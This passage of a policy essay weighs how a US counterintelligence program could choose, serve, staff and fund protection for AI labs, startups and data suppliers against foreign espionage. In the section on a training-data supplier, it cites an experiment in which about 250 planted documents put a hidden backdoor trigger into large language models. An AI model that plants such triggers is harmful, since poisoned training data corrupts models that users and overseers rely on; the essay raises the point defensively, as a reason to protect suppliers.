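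Feith also says China is actively looking for these companies through investors, suppliers, recruiters and hackers. *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024), a booklet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, partly supports this claim. It warns that certain states are targeting "emerging technology companies of all sizes," particularly those with weak security. That doesn't establish that China usually finds them before Washington does. Feith's main example of AI theft is Leon Ding, who stole from Google, which was not an overlooked company.

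He concludes that the government should offer help when companies cross "identifiable thresholds," but he doesn't specify any. He wants the intelligence agencies to lead an effort with the FBI and several departments to find the companies that qualify. His argument gives officials a good reason to start looking, but they would still need a test for deciding which companies to admit.

### Six possible tests

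The table compares six tests that a program could use. The entries are judgments about how each would work, not results from a trial.

| Test | Data needed | Wrongly includes | Misses | Goes out of date | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government list of critical technologies | The firm's field of work | Ordinary firms in a listed field | Suppliers, and fields not yet on the list | Over a few years | Describe its work in the list's terms |
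| Computing power used in training | The size of its training runs | Big spenders with unremarkable models | Firms with efficient methods, and firms that train nothing | Within a year or two | Pad a training run to get in, or split one to stay out |
| A model's measured abilities | Access to the model, and skilled testers | Firms that lightly adapt someone else's model | Chip designers, suppliers, and methods not yet used in a strong model | With each generation of models | Train for the tests, or hide abilities |
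| Evidence of targeting | Intelligence, and reports from firms | Firms that report every odd email | Firms that nobody is watching | Within months | Exaggerate an approach |
| Value to the military | Contracts, and advice from military planners | Contractors with easily replaced products | Commercial technology with no military buyer yet | When contracts or military plans change | Take a token defense contract |
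| The firm's own request | An application | Nervous firms with little to steal | Firms that don't know they are targets | Slowly, if firms can apply at any time | Overstate its importance |

**Technology lists.** The closest existing model is the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, an executive order issued on June 22, 2026. It directs the FBI director to propose the staff needed to expand the bureau's quantum counterintelligence team, which is to share threat information with government, company and university researchers. Other agencies must coordinate their quantum security outreach with the team. The order sets no eligibility criteria for individual firms.

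That can work in a field as small as quantum computing. AI is much larger, and a list that included "artificial intelligence" could admit thousands of companies, from frontier labs to firms that sell chatbots to dentists. A technology list is therefore more useful for deciding what expertise the program needs than which firms get an agent.

One objection to naming individual firms is that the list would show adversaries where to look. A foreign service would learn almost nothing from seeing OpenAI on it, but if it saw an obscure startup, it would learn that American officials had examined the company and thought it worth protecting. The usual answer is to publish the criteria and keep the names confidential. That is probably right, though foreign services can steal a confidential list.

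The government could reduce the damage by letting each FBI field office keep only its own list, but analysts would then find it harder to notice one recruiter approaching firms in several cities. Firms may also reveal their membership to impress investors, so the program should copy the rule that forbids cleared companies from using their clearance in advertising.

A test based on **computing power** is attractive because officials can set a clear threshold and a lab already knows roughly how much computing it uses. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models.

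For counterintelligence, though, this measure can exclude a firm just as it becomes a more valuable target. Suppose a lab would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and then discovers a method that needs only a quarter as many. Its training run falls to 5 × 10²⁵, below the old American threshold, so the program would drop the lab even though the discovery makes it more attractive to spies. Mahmood also says that experiments use most of the computing power at many frontier developers, so the size of one training run may be a poor guide to the research behind it.

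A program could select firms by the measured abilities of their models, which are closer to what a foreign government would want. The June 2026 AI order uses this approach for its "covered frontier models," but only for cyber abilities. Agencies had until August 1 to develop the classified tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to the classified process. A support program should not classify its criteria, because founders can't easily ask for help if they aren't allowed to know who qualifies.

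The government would also need people who could do the testing. Tim Fist told the House science committee in 2025 that the government needed a team able to predict what unreleased models could do, including people who had worked on frontier models. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, had only 20 to 30 full-time employees when Mahmood testified in April 2026, and two policy documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks. A staff that size might test the leading models, but it couldn't screen hundreds of startups.

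Eligibility tests based on computing power or abilities would also favor incumbents. The largest labs would qualify first, and they can already pay for security teams. A small competitor would face the same spies without government help, and customers might treat its rival's admission to the program as an official endorsement.

There is still a good case for including the largest labs. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts* describes frontier AI as only one part of the AI ecosystem but, strategically, "an especially important part." Those labs also can't buy the government's intelligence at any price. The program could include them and reserve a fixed share of its agents' time for firms with fewer than 100 employees.

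**Evidence of targeting** is the most direct sign that a firm needs help, but most of the visible evidence comes from large labs. Mahmood cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in attempts to copy its models' capabilities. A startup that doesn't sell access to a model can't collect evidence like that, and it may have nobody who would recognize a spy at a conference.

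Evidence that a firm is being targeted also tends to come late. ITIF (2025) recommends that the government concentrate on preemption rather than investigation, and a program that waits for an approach before serving a firm has lost some of its chance to prevent one. Signs of targeting are more useful for deciding which member gets an agent's attention in a given week than for deciding which firms to admit.

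An entry test that predicted targeting from the number of employees with ties to China would be nearly useless, because it would flag almost every major lab. Mahmood cites a 2022 estimate that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions did their undergraduate degrees in China, and treats this as a serious vulnerability. The test would also give firms a reason to avoid hiring people because of where they studied. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some participants at a June hearing of the House China committee cautioned against broad anti-China measures. That caution is fair, and it is also practical here because a program needs these researchers to report approaches.

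**Value to the military.** Contracts are easy to check, but they are a poor guide to what a foreign government wants. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which told the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI, has this problem. Mahmood notes that the standards cover only labs that contract with the Pentagon, although some frontier labs no longer sell to it. One broader test would be to ask military planners which commercial technologies they would least want an opponent to acquire. They would probably be better at recognizing the value of an improved drone battery than that of a cheaper way to train an AI model.

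One way to choose firms is to let them apply. Founders know as soon as their prototype works, which may be months before any official does, but they may not know that a foreign intelligence service would want it. An article on Lawfare argues that most businesses haven't fully recognized the threat from foreign states. A program that relied only on applications would miss firms that are unaware of the threat.

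A firm's customers, its investors or a state official could also nominate it. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Opens Full Committee Hearing to Examine States on the Frontlines* (2026) describes states building their own counterintelligence capabilities "in the absence of federal action." The states' help would be uneven, though. Defense One reports that Seth Jones told the same committee that many states aren't well equipped to track Chinese spying.

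### Whether help would lead to control

A firm that asks to join may still worry that the government will gradually take control of its research. The June AI order has already prompted this concern. Holland & Knight (2026) says the order's language against mandatory preclearance seems to respond to fears that federal review could become an approval process in practice. The law firm also expects developers to face growing pressure from customers, policymakers and partners to take part in voluntary security assessments.

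Feith proposes that the government offer voluntary help first and impose stronger duties only if a company later receives classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. This would avoid turning every promising startup into a classified defense contractor. The approach suits a startup that wants advice about a suspicious investor.

It is less reassuring for a startup that hopes to become a frontier lab. In the same testimony, Feith says frontier labs should meet "serious standards" for monitoring, access and incident response as part of a security compact with the government. Mahmood goes further and suggests that Congress consider letting the Pentagon impose security standards on all American AI labs, including those that aren't contractors. Those standards might be worthwhile, but a founder could reasonably see the voluntary program as a first step toward them.

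Feith illustrates his threshold with a scene from the film *Oppenheimer* in which a colleague warns the physicist that the government is watching his political associations because he is "actually important." The real Oppenheimer later lost his security clearance, so the scene may illustrate the founders' fear better than the help Feith wants to offer them.

The program's written terms could ease some of that fear. They should let firms leave at any time and bar officials from treating membership as a finding that a firm's research needs government approval. Congress could still change the terms later, so these promises would only reduce the risk.

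### Three firms that divide the tests

Three invented companies can serve as examples. The first is a lab with 3,000 employees that sells a frontier model and has no military contract. The second is a 30-person startup with a training method that cuts the computing needed by three-quarters. The startup has used the method only on small models, and five people fully understand it. The third is a supplier whose 200 employees write and check training examples for four large labs. Some of these employees log in to the labs' systems.

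| Test | Large lab | Startup | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| List that includes AI | In | In, with thousands of others | Probably out, as a staffing business |
| Computing power | In | Out | Out |
| Measured abilities | In | Out | Out |
| Evidence of targeting | Probably in | Out until somebody notices an approach | Out until somebody notices an approach |
| Value to the military | Out if only contracts count | Out if only contracts count | Out |
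| Own request | In if it asks | In if a founder sees the danger | In if a manager sees the danger |

The lab qualifies under almost any test. The startup fails the two numerical tests, although its method might be very valuable to China. Feith calls computing power China's principal chokepoint, and this method would let Chinese developers do about four times as much training with the chips they have. Stealing it might not help them immediately. Mahmood notes that trade secrets often take significant extra work to use, whereas a thief can run stolen model weights right away. But the startup has only five people, so a few hours of an agent's time could do a lot to protect it.

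The supplier has no important technology of its own, so most of the tests miss it. A foreign service would want its access to the labs. One recruited employee might reveal what four labs were working on, or tamper with the examples they train on. Mahmood cites an October 2025 experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in models with 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model. A lab might catch the bad examples before training, and the experiment doesn't establish that a supplier could corrupt a frontier model, but it is a good reason to include suppliers.

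No single test handles all three firms well. A better rule would let any firm apply and let others nominate it. Officials and technical advisers would then ask what a foreign government could do with the firm's secrets or access that it can't do now. With the lab's secrets, that government could run a frontier model. The startup's method would let it train more with scarce chips, and the supplier's access would let it see into four labs. Officials could still use computing power and test scores as a reason to call a firm that hasn't applied.

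This kind of judgment is slower than applying a numerical test, and it leaves more room for favoritism and mistakes. Officials should give rejected firms a reason where classification allows, and let them apply again when their work changes. They should also review members every year and drop those whose secrets have become public or whose access has ended, so that agents have time for new firms.

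## Deciding what the program offers, who runs it and what it costs

Once officials have chosen the firms, they have to decide which services to offer. Bulletins and an annual visit would cost little but wouldn't reveal whether a startup's new investor is working for Beijing. An agent who knew the startup well might find out, but would probably have to come from FBI squads that are already understaffed. The choice of services therefore largely determines which agency could run the program and how many firms it could take.

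### What to offer

Feith proposes the most detailed list of services. Firms that meet his threshold would get better threat intelligence, a designated counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments, help with cyber defense, guidance on insider threats, and advice on foreign investment and partnerships. The investment advice would be especially useful to a startup, which may have a week to accept an offer and no way to find out who is behind the fund.

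The list is weaker on what happens after a firm reports something. Feith says a founder who faces a suspicious approach should know whom to call and get useful help, but his list doesn't specifically include an assessment of the report, a warning or an investigation. A program could fill part of this gap with deadlines, such as acknowledging every report within one working day and replying within ten, even if only to say "we have nothing we can share." Agents could send this reply whether they had found nothing or opened a case, so it wouldn't alert a suspect. Reports from cleared contractors don't have such a deadline now.

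No agency can promise to warn a firm about every spy, because some warnings would expose a source. But whenever an agency learned that a foreign service was targeting a member firm, the program could require a named official to decide within a set time whether to warn the firm, and to record the reason for any refusal. American intelligence agencies have followed a similar rule since 2015 for threats of murder, serious injury and kidnapping. Nvidia might still not have received a warning under such a rule, but there would be a record of who decided against one.

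Feith proposes a compact in which the government would give frontier labs classified intelligence, coordinate with them quickly after incidents, and help them with investigations and vetting. In return, the labs would meet the security standards he wants.

Vetting is the riskiest part of the program for foreign-born staff. Suppose a lab asks the government about a researcher whose parents live in Shanghai, and an official replies only that there are "some concerns." The lab may quietly hire someone else, and the researcher may never learn why. Feith says that security measures must protect civil liberties and should look at conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity. That is better than looking at birthplace, but a vague answer from an official could still end a researcher's career.

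Some evidence suggests that companies don't already behave this way. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), economists at Harvard and Berkeley, studied economic espionage against American firms. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026), firms did not discriminate in employment based on perceived espionage risk or cut back on patenting with foreign inventors. The finding is about firms in general, and AI labs may behave differently. Still, a government program could easily introduce such discrimination.

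A program should therefore leave out vetting at first, since none of the other services depends on it. If Congress later adds vetting, it should limit the checks to a few jobs with access to a lab's most valuable secrets, require the consent of the person being checked, and give anyone who fails a reason and a chance to appeal.

The labs' commitments under the compact raise the fear that voluntary help will turn into regulation. The program could reduce this risk by ensuring that the agent who advises a lab about a suspicious recruiter never grades its security. DCSA's representatives do both jobs for cleared companies, which gives those companies some reason not to confide in them. If Congress wants binding standards for frontier labs, another office should enforce them.

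### The FBI's quantum team

The closest American precedent is the FBI's counterintelligence team for quantum technology. Quantum Zeitgeist's *FBI Battles Foreign Adversaries Targeting U.S. Quantum Tech, Bolstering National Security* traces the team to the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which set up a coordinated federal research program. The team is part of the National Counterintelligence Task Force, which brings the FBI together with other agencies. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) names the Pentagon and the NSA as the FBI's partners in the team.

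When the FBI announced the team on World Quantum Day, it said that companies, universities, national laboratories, investors and users of the technology were contributing, according to IoT World Today. Including investors was a good idea because they often hear about a promising startup before officials do. They may also notice when a rival bidder asks for more technical detail than it needs.

The team's work includes outreach to companies, universities and government research agencies. EEDesignIt's *Safeguarding Quantum Science and Technology* adds that the outreach is meant to help coordinate counterintelligence investigations involving quantum technology. Combining outreach with this coordination is worth copying for AI, because a founder who describes an odd email at a briefing is then talking to people who can get it to an investigator. An office that only gave briefings would have to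 refer the founder elsewhere.

The June 2026 White House quantum order asked the FBI to propose a larger staff and gave it until August 21 to report. The order sets no staffing level and provides no money, and everything in it depends on funding from Congress. *Two New Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, likewise describes much of the quantum orders issued that day as planning instead of funded programs.

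The order's requirement that other agencies coordinate their outreach with the team is more useful. It should spare a startup three visits with three different sets of advice. AI companies need such a rule even more, because the NSA, the FBI, the Commerce Department and others all have reasons to contact them. The order also directs officials to protect quantum technology without unduly slowing innovation. That aim is sensible, but it will do little to help a company unless someone in government has the authority to stop an overzealous agency.

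Jenner & Block advises quantum companies to expect more contact from the team and to review their research security programs accordingly. The advice is prudent, but it may lead companies to prepare for a friendly visit much as they would for an inspection. An AI team could ease companies' worries by publishing what its agents will ask and what they will do with the answers.

There is little evidence on whether the quantum team works. The Chicago Quantum Exchange describes a symposium at Fermilab, a national laboratory in Illinois, where the FBI met quantum developers to discuss threats and build trust, with the aim of creating a national model for cooperation. Holland & Knight's *Quantum Technology* (2026), the program for a January conference, lists a briefing by the team on threats to the field. These events show that the team meets companies, but not that the companies now report more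 approaches, get faster answers or lose fewer secrets.

Defense One reported that AI had no equivalent framework in July 2026. The NSA's work with AI labs is the closest development since then, but it still doesn't give small labs an office to contact.

The president could create an AI team with a similar order, but an exact copy of the quantum team would probably fail because the AI industry is so much larger. Fifteen people in Washington might get to know most of the important quantum companies. A team that size could coordinate work on AI, but it couldn't also take calls from hundreds of labs, chip designers and suppliers. An AI team would need agents in the field offices closest to those firms, and a few technical staff who could explain to agents why someone would want to steal a particular training method.

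### Which agency should run it

Feith's choice of the intelligence agencies to lead makes sense for finding the firms China is interested in, because an intercepted message may be the first sign of that interest. It works less well once a firm needs help, because a founder needs a specific office to call and the intelligence community is a group of agencies.

The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2026 proposed a National Counterintelligence Center, which would have replaced the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) and had more authority over other agencies. Congress had been concerned for years, and in 2022 a Senate Intelligence Committee review examined whether NCSC had the legal authority, resources and structure to do its job. The FBI opposed the House plan, arguing that it would give decisions to people who don't run counterintelligence operations.

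The fiscal 2026 intelligence act became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense act. But in September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) still described NCSC as the primary authority for the national counterintelligence strategy, which suggests the new center never replaced it. Supporters of the new center could try again in a later intelligence bill.

A stronger center could settle disputes between agencies, and might have made someone responsible for deciding whether to warn Nvidia. It wouldn't by itself put an agent in San Francisco, and if it drew experienced people away from the FBI to fill offices in Washington, companies could get less help.

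DCSA is an appealing choice to support uncleared firms because it already has reporting forms, training courses and analysts who compare suspicious contacts across companies. But its mission is tied to cleared industry, so the president or Congress would need to widen it, and DCSA would still have to pass investigations to another agency. It is also behind on inspecting the contractors it already has.

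DCSA's budget history is another reason for caution. According to GAO, DCSA officials said in 2023 that funding for overseeing contractors had stayed fairly flat since the agency's creation, while funding for other priorities such as background checks had grown significantly. Funding to help AI startups could stagnate in the same way. A more modest step would be to let uncleared firms voluntarily send DCSA the same suspicious contact report that contractors use. DCSA could check it for matches and forward it to the FBI.

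In 2017 ITIF proposed a public-private hub that would combine the government's scattered outreach programs, with companies as contributing partners. It compared the hub to the National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit that Congress funds. The hub would act as an "honest broker," connecting companies facing a foreign threat with the agency best able to deal with it. It would also turn the agencies' concerns into explanations they could publish.

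Under ITIF's plan, a broker could warn an American company what technology it was giving away in a hard-nosed but legal partnership with a foreign company. The FBI often can't help in such cases because there may be no crime to investigate. Some founders would also find a broker easier to approach than an FBI agent.

The disadvantage is that a hub adds a step between the firm and anyone who can act. If the hub's staff couldn't see classified intelligence, they would have to send the hard questions to an agency and wait. Large companies might also dominate a hub they helped run. An AI team could get much of the benefit by appointing one official to receive reports and find the right agency, and letting a firm's lawyer ask general questions without naming the client.

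**Pressure from Congress.** Law professors Deeks and Eichensehr advise Congress to hold hearings, demand records and press agencies and companies to improve, all of which it can do without a new law. They also note that the Nvidia scandal opened the way for tighter export controls on chips. Such controls may keep hardware from China, but they don't give labs someone to consult about suspicious job offers.

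| Proposal | What firms would get | What firms would owe | Who would lead | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feith's partnership | Threat information, a contact, security assessments, and advice on insiders and investors | Nothing at first, with duties later for firms given classified or sensitive access | Intelligence agencies | Little for voluntary advice, but probably a law for binding lab standards |
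| FBI team for AI | Briefings, threat information and a route to investigators | Nothing | FBI | A presidential order could create it, and Congress would have to fund it |
| Wider role for DCSA | Training, a contact and comparison with other firms' reports | Voluntary reports, unless Congress added duties | DCSA | A broader mission, by order or law |
| National Counterintelligence Center | Better coordination, but little direct help | Nothing | A new center under the director of national intelligence | A law |
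| ITIF's hub | A broker and published explanations of threats | A share in the hub's work | A public-private body | Probably a law, and certainly funding |
| Deeks and Eichensehr's call for action | Whatever Congress secures from agencies | Better defenses | Congress first | None for hearings |

The legal changes in the table are judgments about what each plan would require, because most of the proposals don't spell them out.

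An FBI team for AI, with NSA and DCSA staff on loan, is the best starting point. The FBI already has the authority to investigate and offices near most of the firms, and the quantum order provides a model. The main argument against the FBI is that it has moved people away from this work. If its leaders won't reserve agents for the team, another agency would be a better lead.

### What Britain does differently

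Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, advises businesses and universities, whether or not they do classified work, on threats from foreign states and terrorists. In 2023 it replaced a body that had concentrated on national infrastructure, because the government wanted to reach more of the economy.

A British startup can read the authority's non-binding advice without applying, finding a sponsor or passing an eligibility test. The authority also runs a campaign, Think Before You Link, that teaches people to recognize fake recruiters on professional networking sites. An American founder may have to work out whether to call the FBI, the NSA or a military service before getting advice.

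The two countries already share some of the advice. Both contribute to Secure Innovation, guidance for technology startups from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. In the American version, ODNI tells founders to ask whether a potential partner's home government could force it to share their data, and whether the deal might put off future investors. It also suggests designing computer systems so that a partner sees only what it needs.

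A founder can't answer all of these questions. They can check in minutes whether a partner is under American sanctions, but they may need intelligence that only a government has to find out whether the partner's chief executive reports to an intelligence officer. Britain's public advice doesn't solve that problem, and the authority can't give every company its own adviser.

The United States could copy the single public entrance without creating another agency. An FBI team for AI could put its advice, reporting form and telephone number on one page and give basic help to anyone who used it. Only firms that passed the entry test would get a named agent. Rejecting a startup by mistake would also do less harm, because the startup could still send the team a suspicious email.

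### What it would cost to serve 200 firms

DCSA's spending gives a rough starting point for estimating the program's cost and staffing. In fiscal 2025, the agency spent $163.2 million and employed 479 people to oversee more than 12,500 cleared facilities, or about $13,000 per facility and one employee for every 26 facilities.

At the same rate, serving 200 firms would take about eight employees and cost $2.6 million a year. If the program divided its staff as DCSA does, only about five of the eight would work in the field, and each would have 38 firms. They could return calls and visit each firm once a year, but they would struggle to know any of them well.

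At 20 times that intensity, the program would have 153 employees and cost about $52 million. Each field employee would serve about two firms, which would be excellent service for a frontier lab but far too much for most startups.

A mixed plan would make more sense. Each of the ten largest labs could have its own agent, and the other 190 firms could share 19 agents, or one for every ten firms. Fifteen analysts would check reports against intelligence, and six people would handle management, training and legal advice. The total would be 50 employees, or about six and a half times DCSA's intensity.

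| | DCSA's intensity | Mixed plan | 20 times DCSA's intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 8 | 50 | 153 |
| Firms for each agent or field employee | 38 | 1 for the largest labs, 10 for the rest | 2 |
| Annual cost at DCSA's spending per employee | $2.6 million | $17 million | $52 million |
| Annual cost at the FBI's requested spending per position | $3.6 million | $24 million | $73 million |

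The bottom row uses the FBI's fiscal 2027 request of $73.2 million for 154 more counterintelligence positions, or about $475,000 each. DCSA's figure is about $341,000 per employee. The FBI's cost per position could turn out higher, because the Justice Department counted the 154 positions as 79 full-time equivalents in the first year.

DCSA's figures are only a rough guide because they mostly cover work an AI startup wouldn't need, such as checking how contractors store classified documents and approving their classified computer systems. The $163.2 million also includes contractor support and part of the cost of a new database. On the other hand, GAO's count covers industrial security personnel and may not include all the counterintelligence agents who help contractors.

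Firms are also hard to compare with facilities, because a cleared facility can be a small office while one AI company may have thousands of employees in several cities. A new program would also have some fixed costs, such as secure rooms and access to classified networks. Eight people might need nearly as much secure space and network access as 20, so the smallest version could cost a good deal more than $2.6 million.

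A program that includes vetting would need a very different budget. DCSA spent about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people during roughly the same period that it spent about $100 million a year on industrial security. The vetting total covers a very large number of people across government and industry, so it doesn't predict the cost of checking a few hundred lab employees. But sponsors of a proposal that includes vetting should price the vetting separately.

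Even the mixed plan would need 50 employees, equal to about a third of the new counterintelligence positions the FBI requested, and the bureau wanted those positions partly to rebuild existing capacity. If Congress created the program without adding money, the FBI would have to take agents off other cases, possibly including investigations of spies inside the government. It would be safer to start smaller, perhaps with 40 firms around San Francisco and Washington, and expand only after the bureau had filled the new positions.

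A company that can hire a large counterintelligence staff doesn't need the government to pay for its training or door locks. Anthropic made 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026, according to Ma, which is more than the 29 agents in the mixed plan.

The public still has an interest in stopping the theft. Kao and Tadepalli found that exports in American industries targeted by spies fell by 60% over a decade. If that is even partly right, the damage goes well beyond the company that lost its secrets. Firms that spies targeted unsuccessfully did not suffer the same losses, which supports the economists' view that theft caused the losses at individual firms. The estimate for whole industries is less certain, because China may steal most from industries in which it already plans to compete. That estimate also shouldn't be applied directly to AI.

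The same study found that firms hardly changed how they managed innovation in response to espionage, which the economists called puzzling. One likely reason is that a company bears the full cost of protecting itself but only part of the cost of a theft. NCSC adds that the private sector lacks the resources and expertise to stop foreign theft alone. Nvidia has the money, but no company has enough access to intelligence to do it alone.

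Companies and the government could each pay for the work they are best placed to do. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2022), Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, said companies were best placed to know what was valuable and to protect it. She wanted the government to do more to find and disrupt foreign intelligence operations. Large labs should therefore pay for their own guards, training and internal investigators, and receive from the program only the intelligence and official contacts they can't buy. The program could also give startups free training and security assessments. It shouldn't charge anyone for a warning, because an official might then hesitate to call a firm that hadn't paid.

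### How to tell whether it works

An official who wants to know whether the program works should first check how many of the firms that sent reports got a reply by the deadline, and how many got an answer they could use. The program's managers will be tempted to count briefings instead, because that is easier. Under the mixed plan, 1,000 reports a year would mean about 67 for each of the 15 analysts, or more than one a week. A growing backlog would be an early sign that the program had admitted too many firms.

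An outside body such as GAO should ask the firms directly about the help they received and keep their answers anonymous. Military investigators and executives gave DiMolfetta different accounts of the same help, so a program that surveyed only its own agents could easily miss the firms' complaints.

Officials could also test whether training changes what employees do. With a company's permission, they could send one employee a fake consulting offer and see whether that person reported it. If 400 firms qualified for the program and it had room for 200, officials could choose the 200 by lottery and compare their reporting rate with the rate at the firms still waiting.

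The test would need about 170 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 35%, the rate in the MITRE experiment, to 50%, so one employee at each of the 400 firms would be enough. The largest labs and any firm facing an urgent threat should be admitted without a lottery and left out of the comparison. Officials should tell employees about the experiment afterward and must not punish anyone who failed to report the offer, or the test could make people more afraid of the security team.

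The record of decisions about warnings would provide another measure. An inspector with the right clearances could check how long officials took to decide, how often they refused, and whether their reasons still held up a year later. The public could see the totals without the firms' names. If the program considered 30 warnings and delivered none, officials would need to explain why, even if every refusal had looked reasonable at the time.

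The inspector should look for harm to employees too. If most reports about staff concerned people born in China, and few of those reports described any suspicious conduct, the program would be encouraging profiling however good its written rules were. Officials should then correct the training and stop accepting reports that mention only a person's background.

Actual losses matter most but are the hardest to measure. A company may not discover a theft for years, and the damage to exports that Kao and Tadepalli measured built up over a decade. Congress can't wait that long to decide whether to keep paying. It could fund the program for three years and state in advance what would justify renewal, such as useful replies to most reports and a clear rise in the share of test approaches that employees report. If the program missed those targets because it had too few analysts, Congress could fund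 more. If it had enough staff and firms still found the help useless, the money would do more good in the FBI's ordinary counterintelligence squads.
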